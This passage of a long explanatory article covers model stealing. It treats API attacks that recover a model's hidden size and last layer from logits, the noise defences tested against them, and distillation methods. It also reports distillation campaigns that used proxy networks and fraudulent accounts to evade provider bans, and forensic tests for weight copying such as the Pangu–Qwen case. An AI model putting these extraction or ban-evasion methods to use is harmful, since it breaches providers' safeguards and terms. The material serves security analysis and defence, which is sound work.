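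From the hidden size, Finlayson and colleagues inferred that the model probably used around 7 billion parameters at a time, as most known transformers of that width do. This inference is much weaker than the estimate of the hidden size itself. The hidden size mathematically limits the rank of the logits, but the parameter count depends on how OpenAI designed the rest of the model. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged that the total could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model.

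They also found that once an attacker has collected h independent sets of answers, the values of h tokens in a new answer are enough to calculate the rest. In the five-token example, someone who knows the first two columns and learns that a new prompt gives A = −1 and B = 3 can work out C, D and E without querying the model for them.

Finlayson and colleagues thought providers should consider leaving this access open, because customers could use it to check whether a provider had quietly changed a model. They also argued that knowing the hidden size doesn't help a competitor improve its own model. That is probably true of the hidden size alone, but OpenAI evidently wanted to keep it secret.

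### What the providers closed off

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers had suggested several defences, including removing logit bias and refusing queries that combine it with log-probabilities. Refusing those queries would make the attack about ten times as expensive but would not prevent it. An attacker can still gradually raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the highest one.

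The weakness existed for some time before the providers acted. The researchers write in their own summary, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, that they first found the method in 2020. Nobody knows whether anyone else used it in the meantime, because the queries would have looked like unusual but permitted use of a paid service.

Reports differ slightly on how completely providers have blocked this method. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, write that major models no longer offer the specific queries used in the 2024 attack. But *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI API that still offered logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token, which are enough to find other tokens' probabilities by trial and error.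 The cheap attack therefore seems to be blocked, but a slower one was still possible on at least some models in mid-2025. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that an attack without access to log-probabilities would cost more than $16,000 instead of about $500, which a competitor could easily afford.

Boyle and colleagues tested a different defence, which adds noise to the logits. Simple versions fail in instructive ways:

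- If the noise is random each time, an attacker can repeat the same prompt and average the answers. In their tests, about 40 repetitions were enough to weaken the defence.
- If the noise is the same for every prompt, it shifts every column equally and hides almost nothing.
- If the defender sorts the noise to keep the tokens in their original order, the sorted noise itself reveals the hidden size. This happened with Mistral-7B.

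One defense uses a secret key to generate noise that changes with the prompt but stays the same when someone repeats that prompt. Before adding the noise, the system transforms the logits to help keep the most likely tokens near the top. In experiments, this defense resisted all the attacks tested while keeping text quality high.

### Beyond the last layer

In 2024 Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer. Khilar argues that many parameters may be impossible to recover, even in principle. In one of his toy models, the hidden vector has 64 numbers but the inputs vary in only 8 independent ways. 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one matrix can therefore change without affecting any output, so no number of queries can reveal them.

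This rules out an exact copy of the toy model but not a functionally equivalent one, because a thief doesn't need parameters that never affect the output. The share of hidden parameters could also be much smaller in a real language model, which handles far more varied inputs.

Several groups made progress in 2026 on recovering the parameters inside a transformer. Each transformer block contains an attention step, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the result. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows how to recover a single attention head, though it describes the setting as simplified and without immediate implications. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) extends this to several heads. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* and *Curvature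 Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) deal with feed-forward networks that lack the kinks ReLU produces. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had thought in 2020 that the absence of kinks would prevent their attack.

In November, *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) described an attack that recovers working equivalents of all the parameters in one complete block, without separate access to its attention step or feed-forward network. The attack first works out the combined effect of attention, then the feed-forward network, and finally the individual attention heads. It handles two designs, one of which uses SwiGLU, a feed-forward method common in current language models.

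This goes well beyond recovering one matrix, but the attacker has to know the architecture, send inputs without the signals that normally mark each token's position, and see the output of that one block. A customer of Kimi K3 would see only the output after 93 layers, and an error in recovering one layer would make the next harder to recover.

A frontier model's size is also an obstacle. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, so each token it generates can convey at most about 17 bits of information. Its published weights occupy about 12.5 trillion bits. If they can't be compressed, an attacker who sees only text would need at least 720 billion tokens to reconstruct them exactly. A compressed copy would require fewer tokens, and an API that returned probabilities would reveal more per token, but ordinary answers reveal far less than 17 bits per token about the weights.

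None of these papers recovers the full weights of a production language model, but they do prove that a customer can obtain some of a developer's technology by querying the model. The hidden sizes recovered for the five OpenAI models were exact, and the recovered last layers of ada and babbage were accurate except for a transformation that no customer could determine. Whether the law would treat such queries as improper is a separate question. For someone who wants a frontier model's abilities, recovering its parameters is currently far less practical than using its answers to train another model.

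## Training a copy on a model's answers

In distillation, one model, called the student, trains on the answers of another, called the teacher. Nobody has to work out any of the teacher's parameters. The same developer may own both models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), for instance, describes how DeepSeek trained specialist versions of its V4 model and then distilled them into one.

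### From prompts to a trained student

The technique goes back to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers who, according to Quanta Magazine, wanted to replace a cumbersome group of models with a single one. Their student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, so it could pick up which wrong answers the teacher considered nearly right. Customers of closed models mostly see only text. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who worked on its open Olmo models, therefore prefers to call today's practice training on synthetic data, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

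The distiller first chooses prompts that require the skill it wants to copy, such as fixing bugs or solving physics problems. These datasets have typically contained around a million prompts, and finding good prompts is now often the hardest part (Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*).

Next, the distiller sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning if possible, because it makes a large difference. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a small student trained on full reasoning traces solved 74.9 per cent of the school-level word problems in the GSM8K test. The same student trained only on final answers solved 6.1 per cent, presumably in part because it had learned to answer without working anything out.

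The third step is filtering. *Watermark Basins* (2026) kept a trace only if the teacher finished its reasoning, did not repeat itself, and gave a correct final answer in the expected format. Filtering is harder for tasks without a checkable answer.

Finally, the distiller trains the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. For each example, training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

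loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's first token, p₂ is the probability it gives to the second after seeing the first, and so on. If the teacher wrote "42" where the student gave "42" a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the token adds 0.22. After training on billions of tokens, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written in similar situations.

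A developer can also use a stronger model to improve its own model, the student, without training it to imitate the stronger model's answers, which is what copying usually means. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank, lists two such uses. One is cleaning training data by having the stronger model pick out errors and duplicates. The other is reward modelling, where the stronger model grades the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error.

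### How close the student gets

The student is at best a functional copy. It has its own weights and architecture, and its developer learns almost nothing about the teacher's layers, training code or recipe. The student picks up the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of task the developer sampled, along with some habits of phrasing. Lambert thinks this is why some Chinese models say they are Claude.

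Training a model on another model's answers can have uneven results, as an experiment on medical questions shows. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on a teacher model's worked answers to questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. It then tested the trained model on 1,273 other MedQA questions and on MedBullets, a separate set of clinical cases.

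| Measure | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, MedQA | 74.7% | 84.1% | – |
| Reasoning steps flagged as containing an error, MedQA | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Correct answers, MedBullets | 53.4% | 57.4% | 76.5% |
| Reasoning steps flagged as containing an error, MedBullets | 65.5% | 78.4% | 44.3% |

The student gained 9.4 percentage points on the kind of question it was trained on, but only 4 on the other cases, which closed about a sixth of the gap to the teacher. Its reasoning got worse on both tests, even though the teacher's was much cleaner. Testing only the exam answers would therefore have made the copy look much better than it was. Part of the cause was that the teacher had produced some of the training traces with the help of a hint. These traces account for about a quarter of the rise in flagged steps on MedQA.

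The share of the gap that a student closes is a useful general measure:

gap closed = (student after − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) reports on a student model with under a billion parameters that learned to summarise text. The student closed 92 per cent of the gap in summary length but only 12 per cent of the gap in faithfulness to the source.

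Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained student models on the reasoning summaries that commercial frontier models show customers. The students improved meaningfully even though the researchers didn't pick out the most useful examples, so distillation can still be useful when customers see only a summary of the full reasoning trace.

Training on text alone doesn't always help much. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B initially scored 15.6 per cent on four sets of contest problems, against 56.5 for its teacher. Training on the teacher's text raised its score to 17.3, while a method that used the teacher's logits raised it to 32.8. That method also had the teacher score the student's own attempts, so the logits may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that withholding logits makes distillation harder,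 as well as parameter recovery.

A copy's size also limits how well it performs. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives figures for the smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and the results depended heavily on the subject. On MATH, a set of competition problems, R1 scored 97.3 per cent and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still scored 83.9. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5, a 32-billion-parameter model 62.1 and the smallest model 33.8. Each question has four options, so the smallest model's score is not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

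Providers can try to make their answers less useful as training material while keeping them useful to customers. Allouah and colleagues tested such defences against a distiller who gives more weight to the answers that help the student model most. Students trained this way were about 50 per cent more accurate than students trained with every answer weighted equally. Allouah and colleagues also proposed a defence with little more than half the computing overhead of the leading alternative, but they concluded that strong distillation is still difficult to stop.

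### What the providers reported

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation campaigns against their models in February 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and routed queries through intermediaries that hid their origin (The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*). Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. CNAS notes that Google did not say who was behind it.

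Anthropic gave the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Approximate share | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, metadata that led to specific researchers |
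| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 20% | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding and tool use by agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounts for very little of the traffic. In some prompts, it gave Claude a finished answer and asked for the reasoning that might have led to it. This method produces written reasoning even when Claude's own reasoning trace is hidden, but that reasoning is a reconstruction and may not match how Claude reached the answer.

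Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary business customer might also switch to a better model, but Anthropic saw the campaign end in the release of a MiniMax model.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so these users went through proxy services, which ran networks of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A single prompt usually looked harmless, but the campaigns were recognizable because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar prompts, all aimed at one narrow skill.

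Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). By that count, Alibaba had more exchanges with Claude than the first three laboratories combined.

In October 2026 the security firm Xint reported a flaw in how OpenAI's service compacts its working material. The flaw let Xint's researchers move reasoning traces from one OpenAI model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper (Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*). The researchers' demonstration doesn't show that any of the accused companies used the flaw.

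### What the American government added

The White House took up the companies' complaints in April. Michael Kratsios, who heads its Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in a memo that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also committed the government to sharing intelligence with American developers.

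Kratsios was much more specific on 22 July, when he wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 and had built an internal platform for switching quickly between ways of accessing American models. Johnson reports that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this.

Lambert thinks Fable 5 is unlikely to have had any impact on Kimi K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models. Fable 5 was itself a recent release when Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). The two positions are not quite contradictory, since Moonshot may have collected Fable's answers and used some in a late stage of training without getting much from them. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 was ahead of Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks. This suggests that K3 had other sources of ability, but it doesn't rule out distillation,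 since a student can overtake its teacher on some tasks.

In a joint advisory published on 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named six companies and repeated the charge about Fable 5 and Kimi K3. The entry for Z.AI follows Stan's (2026) summary in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

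| Company | Period given | Teachers named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Mainly Claude and GPT models, including Fable 5, with some from Google and xAI |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude 4.1 and 4.5 models, and the GPT-5 family |
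| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", and premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared by teams of developers. They say the companies also switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one, and test whether a provider has tampered with its answers. The agencies still recommend, among other measures, that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

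### Dates that don't fit

The agencies list twelve teacher models that they say DeepSeek used "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Most of these teachers did not exist when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* gives the same date for R1.

| Teacher on the list | Release | A DeepSeek model it could have helped train |
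|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

Later versions explain some of this. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 with R1-0528, which thezvi, in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, judged solid for its price but not at the frontier. DeepSeek also updated V3 several times, and "V3" could loosely cover all those versions. But R1-0528 came out months before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agencies seem to have meant the original R1, since they describe it as released in early 2025. Even if they meant every version of V3, three of the listed teachers appeared after the middle of 2025, outside the agencies' own period.

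The most likely explanation is careless drafting. The agencies may have had a list of models that DeepSeek queried over a longer period and attached it to DeepSeek's two most famous products. Other entries look careless too. OpenAI never released models called "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano", though it did release GPT-4.1 mini and nano. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, but OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to train on its answers.

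These mistakes don't clear DeepSeek, which OpenAI had accused separately. But they make the list unusable as a record of what went into R1 and lower confidence in the details outsiders can't check.

The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from the V3 technical report and covers only the final training run. It excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, so it understates the full cost of developing the model whether or not DeepSeek used distillation.

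### What account records can show

A provider can tell from its records who probably sent the prompts and what the model answered, but not what the customer did with the answers. Anthropic's case against MiniMax comes closest to showing this, because the traffic matched the development of a particular model. For the other laboratories, Anthropic inferred the purpose mainly from the content and pattern of the prompts.

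The totals may also include ordinary use. The agencies say that MiniMax's staff used Claude Code for their own programming. An engineer in Shanghai who asks Claude to fix a bug may be breaking Anthropic's regional restrictions, but isn't distilling anything unless MiniMax saves the answer for training. Anthropic has not published the records that outsiders would need to separate ordinary use from distillation, and separating them is harder because the proxies often mix customers together.

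The agreement among several accusers is some evidence for their claims, but it is weaker than it first appears because their accounts may not be independent. Anthropic says that industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. By early April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing data on distillation through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and later that month the government promised to share its own intelligence with them. The September advisory may therefore rest partly on the same company records as the February reports. The agencies could also have intelligence from inside the Chinese companies, and Kratsios's description of Moonshot's internal platform is a possible sign of this, but they have not published any.

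Evidence from the models themselves would be more independent, though tests for it also have problems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones (Fedasiuk 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* cites a study that placed Qwen-Max, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 among the models most likely to have learned from other models.

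People at several of these companies very likely used American models on a large scale through accounts that broke the providers' rules. At least MiniMax and Moonshot likely trained on some of the answers. The public evidence about which answers went into which model is much weaker.

### The replies

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. The day after the advisory came out, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", and the ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) adds that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Moonshot had not answered CyberScoop's questions in July, and DeepSeek had not publicly responded to OpenAI's February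 memo by late April.

The companies' silence is weak evidence that they distilled Claude, because an innocent company that wanted to stay out of a dispute between two governments would also have reason to keep quiet. The ministry issued a general denial that did not address the accounts, the metadata or the proxies.

An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the United States has used distillation as a priority issue to align its companies, Congress and government agencies. The accusers do have interests at stake. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and its February report presented distillation as a further reason for them. Those interests are a reason to want the underlying records, but they don't explain away the 24,000 accounts.

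Some Chinese researchers have been more open about distillation than their government. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University as saying that Chinese AI companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts". It also cites an interview in which a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread.

### How much distillation explains

The American agencies call distillation "the core" of the six companies' development strategy. Independent estimates are generally lower.

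Lambert estimated that the traffic Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, the dataset for the equivalent stage of Olmo 3's training held about 20 billion tokens. He thought the Moonshot and MiniMax traffic was enough to improve a model meaningfully, but that DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect.

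CNAS draws a stronger conclusion from the same figures, writing that even divided among the three laboratories, the tokens exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune R1. The arithmetic doesn't support this. An equal split would give each laboratory about 8 to 21 times that amount, and the split was far from equal. On Lambert's assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's dataset.

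Counting tokens is a crude measure. Lambert points out that answers from a stronger teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, and that open projects have often found that the best teacher is a smaller, less obvious model.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to estimate how much computing power distillation saves, using evidence from the smaller models trained on R1's answers, the Olmo 3 project and OpenAI's "mini" models. It guessed that distillation could let a developer come close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less, which is roughly the gap between some Chinese companies and the American leaders. The saving can be much larger for one narrow skill. "Several times" is a rough figure because the three cases measure different things and the evidence is, as Epoch AI said, patchy.

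The main argument for a smaller effect is that a model learns from its own attempts during reinforcement learning, and another model's answers can't replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a start on problems it couldn't otherwise begin to solve, and that the large gains come afterwards. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently, which shows that even this start is optional. Beren's company, Zyphra, also distils from other models, so he has a stake in how people see the practice, but the R1 result doesn't depend on his claims.

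A stronger model can still help during reinforcement learning by grading the student's attempts, and Anthropic caught DeepSeek using Claude this way. CNAS thinks this grading is especially valuable when success is hard to judge, such as when a model has converted a whole codebase into another programming language. Lambert replies that graders are unreliable, that a model like Fable is too expensive to use at the necessary scale, and that Anthropic reported very few samples. He seems right about the cases on record, though that could change if graders become cheaper.

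CNAS also argues that the companies are well-funded and in a fierce market, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" to run these campaigns for no benefit. That is a good reason to think distillation helps them, but it doesn't show that the benefit is large, because the campaigns cost little. As Beren observes, laboratories can instead pay human experts to write worked solutions, as American ones do, and Chinese firms probably prefer distillation because it is cheaper and less trouble.

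Nobody outside the companies can determine by experiment how much distillation has helped Chinese models. That would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and CNAS estimates that such runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well at coding and science and worse at abstract puzzles. This could be because their developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy, or because they concentrated on the skills that sell.

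The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work therefore goes beyond the published evidence. Distillation probably saves much time and computing power for a developer entering a field where American models are well ahead, and less once the developer is running its own reinforcement learning. Fedasiuk expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and losing access to the best teacher models might widen that gap. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories most, since large technology companies have their own data.

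A cut-off would also not undo what open models have already learned. If Kimi K3 did learn from Claude, another developer can now copy some of the same behaviour from K3's published weights or visible reasoning, without an Anthropic account.

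## Testing whether one model was copied from another

Account records can show who queried a model, but not what a rival built with the answers. To link a particular rival model to the original, an examiner needs evidence from the rival's model or from the records of how its developer made it. This evidence could support any of three findings:

- the rival's model contains weights from the original;
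- the rival trained its model on the original's answers;
- the rival uses the same idea, which it may have taken or discovered by itself.

An examiner who has both weight files can often show almost beyond doubt that the models share weights. The conclusion is usually weaker when the examiner sees only the models' answers. A stolen idea may leave no trace in either the weights or the answers.

### Comparing two weight files

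*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models started training from independent random weights. Independence is the null hypothesis, the innocent explanation that the examiner tries to rule out. The test produces a p-value, the probability that independent models would look at least this similar by chance. An examiner who alleges copying only when the p-value is below 0.001 will wrongly allege it for about one in a thousand independent pairs.

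The test relies on the order of the hidden units, the neurons inside a layer. Reordering them doesn't change a model's outputs, and ordinary training treats them all alike, so each unit's position is random. Suppose two models each have a layer of ten units, and the examiner matches every unit in one with the most similar unit in the other. If one model began as a copy of the other, unit 1 will usually match unit 1, and so on. If the models are independent, every order is equally likely, so the chance that all ten match in order is about 1 in 3.6 million. Real layers have thousands of units, which makes a perfect match by chance far less likely. The test measures how closely the matching follows the original order, then combines the results from all the layers.

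Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share one architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. When they compared Llama 2 with each of four models derived from it, the p-values were too small for ordinary 64-bit numbers to represent. The p-values for Llama 2 and each of four independently trained models ranged from 0.16 to 0.88.

Fine-tuning did little to hide the relationship, even in Llemma, a derived model that had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2, which agrees with Mistral's account of how it built the model. Comparing the models' predictions instead would have been misleading, because CodeLlama derives from Llama 2 but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

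A thief can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which takes almost no computation. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version to deal with this. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a thief who shuffles one set has to shuffle the other in the same way or the model stops working. The second version matches the units twice, once with each set, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results were distributed much as true p-values would be for the 141 independent pairs and were close to zero for related pairs.

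It also coped with heavier changes:

- **Retraining.** The researchers replaced each of 32 feed-forward layers in a Llama 2 derivative, one at a time, with a newly trained layer. The test still linked the model to Llama 2.
- **Pruning.** The test identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to make two smaller models.
- **Splicing.** StripedHyena-Nous-7B has a different architecture from Mistral 7B but takes some of its layers from it. A layer-by-layer comparison of their weights picked out shared parts, including the table of token embeddings.

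A merge that averages two fine-tuned versions of one base model should be detectable too, because both versions keep the base model's units in the same order.

To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights and a different data order. Four tests, each run at four stages of training, gave 16 p-values between 0.027 and 0.93. Only one was below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce.

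These tests can't detect distillation, and Zhu and colleagues don't intend them to. A student model that starts from its own random weights counts as independent of its teacher, even if it trained only on the teacher's answers.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which means enlarging a trained model and training it further.

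*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) used a very simple method to compare two models. Each layer of a transformer has four attention matrices: query, key, value and output. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, which measures how widely they vary. This gave four curves per model, one for each type of matrix, showing how the standard deviation changed from layer to layer. They rescaled the curves and calculated the correlation between each curve and its counterpart in the other model. A correlation of 1 means that the two curves have exactly the same shape.

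The correlations were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also found close matches between models already publicly known to be related, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from another of its models.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and called it the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab also said it trained the model from scratch.

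The accusers also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei replied that it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). That is a reasonable explanation for the notice in the code. The notice is weak evidence of where the weights came from, because a developer can use Qwen's published software to run its own weights.

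Critics objected, with good reason, that similar standard deviations are not enough to show copying. The method reduces millions of weights in each matrix to a single number, and two smooth curves can easily correlate. It also has no null hypothesis from which to estimate how often independent models would score 0.927. Models within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues regard as natural variation among models that share training infrastructure and methods. If shared methods can bring two models as close as 0.9, a company that closely followed Alibaba's published design might also produce a high-scoring model without taking any weights.

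The original GitHub repository disappeared, but a user re-uploaded it with further checks (sweetsky123, in *LLM-Fingerprint*). Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar patterns in their normalisation weights, activations and attention biases, the last of which most other open models had dropped. *LLM-Fingerprint* accepts that one or two overlaps could be coincidence but argues that there were too many. The number of overlaps is less persuasive than it looks, because a shared design could produce several at once. The accusers also cited messages from people who claimed to work on Pangu, but could not confirm their identities.

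*Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, August 2025) introduced a better test. It compared individual weights, starting with the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. The two models have different vocabularies but share 101,486 tokens. The method finds the rotation that best lines up one model's embeddings with the other's, then checks whether this rotation is simply a reordering of the channels, the positions in each list. Independent training should produce a random rotation, while copied weights should produce something close to a reordering, even if someone has shuffled the channels to hide the copying.

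The score is close to zero for a random rotation and a given reordering, and equals the number of channels for a perfect match. The examiner picks the best of all possible reorderings, so the p-value has to allow for that choice:

p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

Here c is the score and n is the number of channels, which is 5,120 for Qwen2.5-14B. Under this formula, unrelated models of that width should practically never score above about 280, but the score for Pangu and Qwen was 3,862.

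Zhang's results for other pairs show how the test copes with changes to a model:

| Pair | Relationship | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version | Fine-tuned | 10^−3,630,043 |
| Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B | Much further training | 10^−1,384,545 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B and Qwen1.5-MoE | Upcycled | 10^−361,049 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B | Pruned, then trained further | 10^−6,918 |
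| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 | Independent | Not significant |
| Qwen2.5 14B and Pangu Pro MoE | Disputed | 10^−3,222,373 |

These exponents depend heavily on the models' width, and Zhang warns that rounding errors could make the true p-values much larger, so their literal values are unreliable. But rounding errors could not plausibly turn a score of 280 into 3,862.

Zhang also tested whether training on the same data could make two models look alike. Small models trained on the same data from different random starting weights showed no significant match. Models that started from the same weights did match, even after training on different data. By contrast, REEF, an earlier method that compares activations, gave a similarity above 0.8 for some layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which are unrelated. This is a reason to give little weight to the activation patterns that HonestAGI reported.

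The test treats the two models symmetrically, so it can't show which came from the other, or whether both came from a third. Zhang relied on release dates instead, as Pangu came out about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B. On this evidence, Pangu Pro MoE very probably contains weights from Qwen, despite Huawei's denial. Huawei could answer the finding by releasing saved copies of the model from the first days of training, which would show whether it began with random weights.

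Even if Huawei copied Qwen2.5-14B, it did not steal a secret, because Alibaba had published the model's weights for anyone to download. The dispute is about whether Huawei gave credit, kept to the licence and described its work truthfully.

### When only the answers are available

Developers of closed models don't share their weights, so a rival who suspects copying normally has to test a model through its answers. An owner can prepare for this by planting a fingerprint, which means training the model before release to give secret replies to secret prompts. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model never learned these pairs, and the statistic is how often the secret prompts produce the secret replies. If a reply is eight random hexadecimal digits, an unrelated model has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of producing it by chance.

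A similar test exposed the model Llama3-V as a copy of MiniCPM, a Chinese open model. According to Zhang, the prompts were rare inscriptions from ancient oracle bones and the replies were the corresponding modern characters.

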